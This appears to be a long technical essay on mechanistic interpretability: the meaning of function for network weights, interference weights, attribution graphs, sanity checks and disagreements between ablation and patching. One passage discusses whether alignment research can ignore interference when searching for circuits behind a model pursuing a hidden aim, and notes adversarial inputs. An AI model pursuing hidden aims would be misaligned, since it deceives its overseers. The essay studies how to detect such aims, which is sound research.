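Larry Wright proposed a different meaning of "function" in 1973. He held that a part has the function of doing something only if it is there because it does it, and that any other benefit is an accident (Godfrey-Smith 1993, *Functions*). Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed this into the view that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Godfrey-Smith recommends keeping both meanings and not confusing them. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, is less willing to rely on Cummins's meaning alone to explain how bodies and brains work, and argues that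 selected functions help explain this too.

One of Godfrey-Smith's examples fits interference especially well. Heat speeds up the development of fruit flies and makes the adults smaller. Larger flies survive dry conditions better, so this effect is useful where the cool places are dry and harmful where the hot places are dry. Because the effect is an unavoidable consequence of how the flies' bodies work, Godfrey-Smith denies that its function is to adjust their size to the humidity, even where the flies benefit.

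The "IN" to "utions" weight is also a by-product, most likely of useful connections that share its directions. It has a causal effect, but it isn't there because of that effect, so it has no function in Wright's sense. It also doesn't contribute to the model's ability to predict text. It could still have a function in Cummins's sense if it helps explain some other behaviour, such as a strange error on an unusual input.

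Training arranges words according to how often they occur together, so the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" is there at least partly because it helps. It can therefore have a function in both senses, and isn't just good luck like the flies'.

Ablation can measure what a weight does now, but only evidence from training can show why the weight is there. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change as they learn, gives an example. Some neurons in image classifiers respond mainly to one class, and researchers once hoped these neurons would make networks easy to interpret. Later work found that this selectivity was left over from early training and was not a useful mechanism in the finished network.

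### Is training like natural selection?

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a form of artificial selection, in which a set of weights gets its function from its role in lowering the loss. It also notes that training, unlike random mutation, adjusts weights in a direction calculated to lower the loss.

The analogy is also weak because Millikan's account applies to things that descend from earlier copies, and the weights of a single network have no such ancestors. Godfrey-Smith notes that learning in an individual brain raises the same problem. Such learning fits Wright's original formula but not Millikan's stricter version. But dropping the requirement of ancestors brings back an objection it was meant to answer. A small rock in a stream may stay in place only because it holds up a larger one, but few people would call that its function.

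Training also adjusts virtual weights only indirectly, through the parameters they share. Even if it had selected every parameter for some effect, it would have left many connections between features unselected.

### Can alignment research ignore interference?

Olah and colleagues describe interference weights as "essentially noise". They tentatively think that researchers studying alignment (whether a model's aims and behaviour are what people intend) may be able to ignore them. At the least, they think these weights probably matter much less than real ones. But they aren't fully convinced, and they say the claim needs serious scrutiny. They suspect the answer may determine whether researchers can ever understand a whole model from its weights.

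There is a reasonable case for their view. A model that pursues a hidden aim across many situations presumably needs organised circuits, and training is unlikely to produce them as a by-product. Someone looking for these circuits could start with the weights that training made useful.

The case against dismissing interference as noise is strongest for rare failures. A weight that counts as interference because it has no use on the training data may still do harm on other inputs. Adversarial examples show that an attacker can search for inputs on which many small overlaps add up. Even without an attacker, a widely used model will receive inputs that its training data hardly covered. Researchers who treated every overlap as noise could also discard useful connections, although measuring each weight's effect on the loss would avoid that mistake.

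It therefore seems safer to ignore interference when studying what a model has learned to do than when studying the worst it might do. The pruning experiment on the one-layer language model could help test this. Removing the least effective 70% of its virtual weights barely changed the loss, but the test text came from the same collection as the training text. Comparing the full and pruned models on unusual and adversarial inputs would show whether the removed weights matter there.

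## When does attribution mistake interference for a circuit?

Even an exact estimate of a component's contribution doesn't show that the contribution is useful. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, feature 2 reads 0.618 when only features 1 and 3 are active, and any sound method will attribute 0.309 to each of them. A researcher could conclude that the network infers feature 2 from features 1 and 3, when the reading occurs only because their directions overlap with feature 2's.

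Estimates can also be inaccurate. Each method holds some part of the network fixed, and it misses whatever works through that part.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution multiplies what a component adds to the residual stream by the matrix that converts the stream into logits. Most transformers normalise the residual stream just before this step, so researchers hold the normalisation scale at its original value so that all components' contributions add up to the logits.

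Attribution can mislead even when contributions add up exactly, as they do in the one-layer model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which has no normalisation. The largest direct contribution from "IN" in that model came from the interference weight to "utions".

The method also misses every effect that passes through later components. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name mover heads attend. The network would still rely on the S-inhibition heads even if their direct contribution to the names' logits were zero.

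### Gradients and saturated units

Attribution patching includes these indirect effects because the gradient runs through all the later layers. But its assumption of linearity fails badly for saturated units, whose outputs barely respond to their inputs.

Suppose a unit turns its input x into 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and the network outputs "yes" if the result is above 0.6 and "no" otherwise. An input of 8 gives 0.9997, so the output is "yes". Setting the input to 0 gives 0.5, which changes the output to "no". But the slope at 8 is 0.00034, and multiplying that slope by the input gives an estimated effect of 0.0027. The true effect is 0.4997, about 186 times as large.

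The estimate can also be too large. At an input of 0, the slope is 0.25, so the estimated effect of raising the input to 8 is 2, four times the true effect. An interference weight that acts on a unit at its steepest point can therefore seem more important than it is.

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline input x̄, which stands for the absence of the input, to the actual input x. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the formula as

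(x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα,

where S is the output. In the example, the slope averages 0.06246 between 0 and 8, and 8 times that is 0.4997, the exact effect.

Integrated gradients depends on the choice of baseline, just as ablation depends on the replacement value. The line from the baseline to the input may also pass through inputs unlike any the network was trained on, such as an image at 30% of its normal brightness, and the slopes there may have little to do with normal operation. Integrated gradients doesn't help with interference either. The slopes in the pentagon are constant before the ReLU, so features 1 and 3 still get attributions of 0.309 each.

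### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces a model's answer to a single prompt through its features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version that Anthropic uses and applied it to an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and help to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting it for the MLPs gives a replacement model. For each prompt, they then held the attention weights and normalisation scales at their original values, and added whatever the transcoder had failed to reproduce as separate error terms. After these steps, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. The contribution of source s to target t is

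A = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is the source's activity on this prompt and w is the effective weight between them.

A source's contribution is its activity times its weight. A source with an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.2 contributes 0.6, and an inactive source contributes nothing, even if its weight is 5. In the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 of the 30 million features were active at each token, so nearly all the possible connections drop out of the graph. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying such graphs.

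Many of the connections that drop out probably are interference. Ameisen and colleagues examined the virtual weights of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens. Even among the very largest positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. They call this suggestive, because a larger sample might have included tokens on which some of these connections matter. (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* attributes the finding to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the original analysis concerns the 18-layer model.)

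Interference between active features stays in the graph. If the pentagon were part of a larger model, the graph would contain connections of 0.309 from features 1 and 3 to feature 2, and nothing would mark them as accidental.

Researchers usually check a graph by suppressing a feature and looking for the predicted changes. This wouldn't expose the mistake, because suppressing feature 1 does lower the reading of feature 2. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct connections are almost bound to pass this test when attention is frozen. The informative predictions are about indirect effects, where suppressing one feature changes a second, which then changes a third.

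### The price of studying one prompt

A graph for one prompt may not describe what the model does on similar prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

Freezing attention can remove the most interesting step from an attribution graph. For example, a model that reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" should continue with "Sally". The graph traces this answer back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it.

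A graph that contains only active features also can't show why a feature is inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. Ameisen and colleagues worked around this limitation by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", but choosing such a comparison requires knowing roughly what to look for.

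The error terms are a more general gap, because nobody can trace them back any further. In one example, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph didn't show where the refusal came from.

The graph also describes the replacement model, which may not work the way the original does. Without error terms, the best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of a set of fairly hard prompts. Adding the error terms makes the outputs match exactly on the prompt under study, but the two models can still compute them differently. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both models in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and they diverged further with each layer.

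Their graphs still helped predict the effects of ablation. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. A feature's total influence on the output, including indirect paths, predicted the effect of ablating it better than its direct contribution did.

### Averaging over many prompts

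To describe connections across all prompts, researchers have to return to the virtual weights and find some way to filter out the interference. Ameisen and colleagues used how often two features are active together. Expected residual attribution, or ERA, is the average amount that source i adds to target j through the residual stream, counting only tokens on which the target is active:

ERA = Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢ · 1(aⱼ > 0)],

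where V is the virtual weight, a is a feature's activity, and the last term is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. Weakly active features often respond to several unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues also defined a target-weighted version, TWERA, in which tokens count in proportion to the target's activity:

TWERA = Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ].

The two measures can rank connections in opposite orders. In this invented example, each source has an activity of 5 whenever it is active, and each target's activity is constant whenever it is active:

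| Virtual weight | Target active on | Source active when target is | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% of tokens | Half the time | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.001% of tokens | Always | 0.0001 | 10 |

ERA favours the connection that operates often, while TWERA favours the one that matters most to its own target, however rare that target is.

Sorting by TWERA helped in practice. One feature in the 18-layer model promotes the names of games, and many of its largest virtual weights led to unrelated features. Sorting by TWERA removed many of these and kept a sensible connection to a feature for ultimate frisbee. But some extremely small weights also rose to the top, because the features they connect were so often active together.

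A connection between two features isn't necessarily useful just because they are often active together. Suppose two features both respond to legal text, each because of the words in the text. They will often be active together, so an accidental weight between them will get a high score, although removing it might leave the model's predictions unchanged or even improve them. ERA and TWERA measure how much one feature adds to another, but they don't account for whether the model's next prediction was right.

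The scores are still reasonable filters. Turner and colleagues found that a modified form of expected attribution gave results similar to effectiveness, their measure of how much a weight changes the output. Olah and colleagues used toy models to test several scores that take little compute, including expected attribution, its target-weighted form and the size of the weight. They checked whether removing high-scoring weights raised the loss. The scores looked much better when judged by how much of the total benefit they recovered than by how many real weights they found. So they may be good enough for finding the most important connections, but a high score doesn't establish that a particular weight is useful.

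Both measures fail for a perfect inhibitor. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so the connection scores zero.

### The newline feature

One transcoder feature in the one-layer model shows how cancellation and inhibition can mislead a researcher. It activates strongly only on newlines and weakly on some other whitespace. Its 50 strongest activations all came from repeated declarations in code, such as lists of variables in Java.

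The feature's largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it detects where a token is. The newline token has only a weak positive weight, and other whitespace tokens have the strongest negative weights.

But position reaches the feature by two paths, directly and through attention. Turner and colleagues measured both inputs at every position in 271 passages and found that they almost cancelled out. When the direct input rose by 1, the input through attention fell by about 0.993 (r² = 0.912). Even at its largest, their sum was only about 30% of the input needed to activate the feature. Together the two paths amount to a roughly constant bias, although either one alone would suggest a position detector.

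The useful signal is the one that attention brings from earlier tokens typical of code, such as "public" and ");". Newlines and other whitespace receive similar amounts of it, so something else has to tell them apart. The negative weights do this. Suppose the feature outputs its total input if that exceeds 5, and zero otherwise (the numbers are invented):

| Current token | Input from attention | Input from current token | Total | Output |
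|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newline | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Other whitespace | 6 | −4 | 2 | 0 |

The −4 keeps the feature inactive on other whitespace. Slope-based attribution gives it no credit, because the output is flat wherever the feature is inactive. ERA also excludes these tokens, because the target is inactive on them.

Turner and colleagues therefore recalculated the feature's output without the weight. In the example, removing the weight raises the total from 2 to 6 and the output from 0 to 6, so the weight was suppressing an activation of 6. Their effectiveness measure, which included this calculation, ranked the whitespace and newline weights near the top.

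### Do attributions depend on what a network has learned?

A network with random weights has no learned circuits. If a method produces equally convincing results on such a network, its results on a trained one are poor evidence of a learned mechanism. Adebayo and colleagues applied this test to saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that contribute most to a classifier's answer. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting from the output layer and working back toward the input.

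Maps made from plain gradients changed a lot, while maps made by guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, hardly changed. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs were scrambled, so the correlation with the original map fell to about zero when signs were included. Some of these maps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no classifier.

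Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images could explain some of the failures. If a digit is the only thing in an image, a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and a correct map would highlight it in both cases. They built tasks in which only one of two objects mattered, for example by training a network to name an espresso placed next to a baboon. On these tasks guided backpropagation also passed, highlighting the espresso in the trained network and both objects in the random one.

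*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) points out that pure noise easily passes the randomisation test, because two noisy maps do not look alike. It also shows that randomising the top layers leaves much of a network's behaviour in place, since the lower layers still ignore the same parts of the image. A faithful map should therefore change only partly. Guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients on the randomisation test, but better at finding the regions that changed the classifier's answer when blurred.

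Given these replies, passing the test is weak evidence that a method works. Failing it is a reason to suspect the method, provided the random network responds to different things than the trained one does.

### Features from random networks

Attribution graphs depend on features that a second network has learned, so those features need a similar check. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to trained and randomised Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which tokens activated the feature. In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for randomised networks as for trained ones.

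In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve structure already present in text, where any given word is rare. Their result doesn't hold everywhere. The same kind of score separated trained from random networks in *Towards Monosemanticity*, which studied a one-layer model, and the gap was wider in the smallest Pythia models.

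*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. They did about as well as ordinary ones (0.73 against 0.72) in a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak. So even a successful intervention on a feature doesn't show that the feature is one of the model's own units.

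These autoencoders could learn more than the word "random" suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with some other direction, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to around 0.6. They present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

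Their experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss because they knew which features the data contained. They combined 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%. All four mainly found the most common features, so a rare feature could take part in a circuit and never appear in a graph.

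*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that two autoencoders trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B from different random seeds shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose regard the features as a useful way to divide up the activity, not a complete list of what the model uses. Transcoders may be more stable, judging by those that Bushnaq and colleagues compared across seeds. Researchers could test whether attribution graphs are stable by training two transcoders from different seeds, drawing a graph of the same prompt with each, and seeing whether the graphs predict the same downstream effects.

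## Why do ablation and patching disagree about the same component?

Ablation measures a component's contribution on one input, whereas patching measures how much that contribution differs between two inputs. Both measure effects directly, which avoids the estimation errors of attribution, but even exact measurements can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows that this can happen in a simple additive model where nothing compensates for the damage from ablation.

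### Contrast and level

Suppose that several components each add something to a score, and that the network answers "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative. A researcher takes one component's activity from a donor input and patches it into the run on a receiver input. If c is the component's contribution, the two interventions change the receiver's score by:

patching: c(donor) − c(receiver)

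ablation: −c(receiver)

Khemais uses "contrast" for the quantity that patching measures in a component, and "level" for the quantity that ablation measures. Neither quantity constrains the other.

If two components each contribute −0.5 on the receiver and +1 on the donor, the receiver scores −1 and the donor scores 2.

| Intervention on the receiver | Component 1 | Component 2 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
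| None | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | No |
| Patch component 1 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Yes |
| Ablate component 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | No |

The results for component 2 are the same. A researcher who only patched would conclude that either component can control the answer, and one who only ablated might conclude that neither matters. The opposite disagreement is just as easy to produce. If a component contributes −2 on both inputs, patching it changes nothing, but ablating it raises the score by 2.

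Both interventions replace the component's contribution with another value, and the score changes by the new value minus the old one. The new value is zero in zero ablation and the donor's value in patching. Mean ablation over these two inputs would use 0.25, which would give the receiver a score of −0.25.

The disagreement comes from the replacement value, and it would remain if researchers never edited any weights. Khemais proves that removing a direction from one component's output weights has exactly the same effect on a given input as removing it from that component's activity. In five trained networks, the two procedures differed by less than 0.00001 logits, which is rounding error. Khemais nevertheless presents the disagreement as one between swapping activity in a single run and editing the weights behind every run.

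### Tests in trained networks

Khemais trained small transformers to look up a value in a list of three key-value pairs. After marker A, the network receives the key itself. After marker B, it receives a different token that stands for the key under a fixed substitution, so it has to undo the substitution before looking up the value.

In one network, patching the output of the first layer's MLP flipped the answer in 85% of cases, but ablating the same output caused errors on only 43% of inputs. Nearly all of these errors were the answers the network would give if it took the displayed token literally, so the ablation had removed the substitution step and left the lookup intact. The two methods disagree less here than in the two-component example because the ablation did cause errors.

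The patch also moved the score slightly past the donor's, with a median shift of 1.043 times the full difference. Khemais takes this overshoot as a sign that several components do the same job. The two-component example doesn't support that reading, because each patch there covers only half the difference between the two inputs. In an additive model, a patch can overshoot only if the other components together shift the score in the opposite direction.

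A larger ablation can remove the errors caused by a smaller one and introduce different errors. In another network, removing one direction from a single attention head made the network wrongly undo the substitution on 93% of inputs with marker A, while it stayed 96.3% correct with marker B. When Khemais also ablated the MLP in the same layer, the network was 99.7% correct with marker A but took the token literally on 97.7% of inputs with marker B.

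A neuropsychologist would call this a very clean double dissociation, even though one lesion contains the other. Shallice's crossover test assumes that more damage to a system never improves performance, but here it did. The cause appears to be the overall level of the logits, which patching does not measure. The larger ablation removed an average of 6.3 logits from the two kinds of input, more than the 4.2 needed to tip both towards the opposite reading.

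The additive model also assumes that removing one component leaves the others' contributions unchanged. This is false for attention heads, because a head's output feeds into the MLP in the same layer. Khemais measured this knock-on effect and compared it with how well the additive model predicted the ablated network's answers. In the first 14 ablations, the additive model succeeded whenever the effect was below 6.78 logits and failed whenever it was above 9.95, with no cases in between.

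That clean separation did not replicate. Across 39 ablations, 25 of them new, nine broke the rule and seven fell in the gap that was supposed to be empty. Khemais withdrew the threshold but kept the weaker claim that predictions get worse as the knock-on effect grows (rank correlation −0.83). A network trained on a different lookup task gave −0.90, but only after Khemais relaxed the criterion for counting a component. The original criterion had picked out just two components in that network.

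In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) then compared the interventions in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model not trained for the purpose. For each of five pairs of IOI sentences, a search by patching selected six of the model's 364 heads and MLPs. One head appeared in all five sets. Patching a set recovered between 67% and 100% of the difference between the two sentences. The effect of setting the same components to zero differed from the patching result by 22.4% to 85.2% of that difference.

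Khemais describes the study's findings as mixed and treats these gaps as evidence that the interventions differ, not as a quantitative test of the theorem. The gaps may support the theorem even less than that, because the comparison changed more than the replacement value. The patches were applied to the run on one sentence and the ablations to the run on the other. In a network that isn't additive, the choice of run alone can change the result.

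### OR gates and AND gates

Noising and denoising swap the same two values of a component's activity in opposite directions, so they would give the same result in an additive network. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that in a transformer, denoising measures the effect that passes through the component alone, which causal inference researchers call the pure indirect effect. Noising measures that effect plus an interaction, which reflects how the component's effect depends on the rest of the network.

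Logic gates give the simplest examples. Suppose the output is 1 when a gate is on, and the gate has two inputs: the component under study and a signal that bypasses it. Both inputs are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

| | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Output of the corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run with the component restored | 1 | 0 |
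| Clean run with the component corrupted | 1 | 0 |
| Pure effect (denoising) | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | −1 | 1 |
| Noising result | 0 | 1 |

Noising therefore misses the component in an OR gate, and denoising misses it in an AND gate.

Whether a network behaves like a gate can depend on what the researcher measures. In the two-component example, noising and denoising both change the score by 1.5, so the components don't interact. But if the researcher records only the answer, the network behaves like an OR gate. Patching one component from the donor into the receiver flips the receiver's answer to "yes". Patching one from the receiver into the donor lowers the donor's score from 2 to 0.5, but its answer is still "yes".

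When the output measure is a smooth function of the residual stream, Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the interaction equals

δ_Mᵀ H δ_B.

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and H is the average curvature of the later layers' response. If those layers respond linearly, H and the interaction are both zero. If both changes are halved and the curvature stays the same, the interaction falls to a quarter of its size.

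Noising and denoising should therefore agree when the two prompts are similar. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found this when they ranked the attention heads of several models by each method. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On the IOI task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it contained three unrelated names. The lowest correlation was 0.10, for GPT-2 XL on a task where the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

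### Opposite verdicts on the same heads

Ablation and patching can disagree widely about single heads in the IOI circuit. In this table, "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero. The effects are changes in the logit difference, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts. The corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Interaction | Noising | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
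|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |

Denoising ranks head 9.6 as the second most helpful of the model's 144 heads, but noising ranks it as the third most harmful. Name movers contribute much less when the rest of the network is processing the clean sentence, possibly because other heads can do part of their work. The S-inhibition and induction heads show the reverse pattern. Their signals are useful only if later heads can act on them, so restoring one of these heads in an otherwise corrupted run does almost nothing.

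Neither ranking recovers the whole circuit that Wang and colleagues described in 2022. Noising's top 26 includes all nine of the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, but some of the backup name movers rank far lower. Denoising's top 26 includes those backup heads but leaves out eight of the nine other heads. Both rankings use average effects, which vary a lot between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than its average.

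The effects of single heads also don't add up to the effect of a group. Noising head 8.6 alone lowers the logit difference by 1.214, and noising head 5.5 alone lowers it by 1.082. Noising both lowers it by about 1.79, less than the sum of 2.30. We would expect this if one head depends on the other's signal, because removing the head that uses the signal does less additional harm once the signal is gone. Similarly, when both inputs of an AND gate are on, turning off either one lowers the output by 1, and turning off both also lowers it by 1.

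More surprisingly, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the logit difference fell by 4.75 when they replaced the activity of the 26 circuit heads with activity from the corrupted prompt, but by only 3.68 when they replaced the activity of all 144 heads. Replacing all the heads had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

The 118 heads outside the circuit explain the difference. Ablating them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. They were helping the model choose the correct name in the first case and pushing it towards the wrong name in the second. No single number describes their contribution, because even its sign depends on whether the circuit is intact.

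Interactions are much rarer in networks compiled by Tracr, which turns human-written code into transformer weights. Researchers often test interpretability methods on such networks because the correct answer is known. Of 129 compiled programs, 99 had essentially no interaction for any component or pair of inputs. Tracr gives every variable in the code its own set of dimensions, orthogonal to the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only if one operation combines two quantities that both differ between the inputs, for instance by comparing two counts. A method that works well on these networks has therefore hardly been tested on the interactions that make noising and denoising disagree in GPT-2.

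### Patching along one direction

A feature rarely occupies a whole component, so researchers often patch only a single direction within one. If h is the activity on the receiver, h′ the activity on the donor, and v a direction of length 1, the patched activity is

h + ((h′ − h) · v) v.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that patching along a single direction can change the answer in the expected way through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. For a patch to work, activity along the direction must differ between the two inputs, and changing that activity must be able to affect the output. A direction can have both properties because it combines two unrelated directions. One is a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but has no effect on the later layers. The other is a dormant direction, which could affect the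 output but stays constant on normal inputs.

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number from input to output through three units. The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The last column shows what happens if a researcher patches from input 5 into input 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units:

| Unit | Value on input 1 | Value on input 5 | Output weight | Value after the patch |
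|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (disconnected) | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Second (dormant) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Third (carries the number) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The patched output is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched the third unit. But the third unit hasn't changed, and the entire effect comes from a unit that is always zero on real inputs. The effect disappears if the researcher patches the first two units completely instead of along one direction, because those units then take the values 5 and 0 and the output stays at 1.

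Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They looked for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. Their method, distributed alignment search, adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching it has the desired effect. They applied it to an MLP that lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the IOI circuit. This MLP has 3,072 neurons and only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected. They also searched the residual stream, where the circuit does carry this information.

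| Activity patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% means the model no longer prefers either name. Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the correct name, but patching a single direction inside it cut the preference by almost half. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the direction's disconnected part, which has no effect on its own. The direction in the residual stream lost little of its effect when they did the same.

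They give a similar explanation for other researchers' finding that a small change to an MLP's weights can alter a fact in a language model, even when the MLP is in a layer that doesn't seem to store the fact. Such an edit might work by activating a dormant pathway.

The MLP might instead contain two real signals about name position that normally cancel out, so that patching one stops the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would then need such a pair. However, cancelling signals do occur, as with the newline feature in the one-layer language model.

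### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion". They argue that activity naturally varies along directions that the next layer ignores, so a correct description of how a network represents something may include these disconnected directions. On this view, the test that removes the disconnected part can reject good explanations along with bad ones.

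They support this with the copying network. The third unit carries the number, but its direction also has a disconnected part. When they patched only the connected part from input 5 into input 1, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seemed to reject the correct answer.

This calculation depends on the length of the connected part, which Wu and colleagues left at 0.447. The original test rescales it to length 1 before patching, which gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes. Rescaling therefore removes the mismatch, although Wu and colleagues say it would make it larger. The copying network is still a poor illustration of the test because it has only one output, so every direction has the same connected part and the misleading direction passes too. The test is more informative for the GPT-2 MLP, which has 768 outputs.

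Wu and colleagues also criticize how the GPT-2 experiment judges success. The direction in the MLP flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They mention a study of another model in which the figure was about 85%. They also point out that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage when nothing of interest has changed. If the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, although the model gave the two names nearly equal probability both before and after.

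GPT-2's average logit difference on this task is well above zero, though, at about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% is roughly 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues had also argued that several components usually share a task, so one component can matter even if changing it alone doesn't flip the answer.

The reply's experiments support this point. Wu and colleagues trained a direction on the output of each attention head in layer 8, and none of these directions flipped any answers. They then trained directions on all the heads but one. Leaving out head 6 or head 10, two of the S-inhibition heads in the original circuit, did the most harm. Counting flipped answers one head at a time would have missed both heads, since neither flipped any answers alone.

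The reply is more persuasive about the experiment on facts, where Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. A search with so much freedom and so little data may find a direction that only produces the desired answer. Wu and colleagues recommend fitting a direction to many examples and testing it on others.

The two groups agree on most of the measurements. Wu and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that flipped about 70% of answers and one in the MLP that flipped about 4%. The groups disagree mainly about what a successful patch is evidence for. The MLP direction has some effect, so there is no illusion if the claim is only that a direction can change the answer. But the result for the whole MLP is evidence against the stronger claim that the model normally carries name position through this MLP.

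Grant and colleagues later found the same problem with a different intervention in their three-unit network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that such tests also assume that different variables correspond to separate parts of the network's activity. Superposition gives a reason to doubt this assumption. Khemais treats the illusion as an established way that patching can overstate a component's importance.

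### When the methods agree

Agreement between methods does rule out some explanations. If patching and ablating a component both change the output, its activity differs between the two inputs and contributes to the output on the receiver. If noising and denoising give the same result, the component's effect on those prompts doesn't depend much on whether the rest of the network is in its clean or corrupted state.

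But agreement doesn't show that the network normally uses the pathway. In the copying network, patching along the misleading direction turns an output of 1 into 5, and patching the other way turns 5 into 1. Ablating the direction on input 5 gives 0, the same as ablating the third unit. These tests all agree, but they all change the output through the dormant second unit. Checking whether the value that unit takes in the tests ever occurs on a real input would reveal the problem.

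Agreement between ablation and patching also doesn't distinguish a useful connection from interference. In the pentagon of five features, feature 1 accidentally influences feature 2 because the two overlap. The overlap is linear, so noising, denoising and ablating feature 1 all give the same value for this influence before any ReLU.

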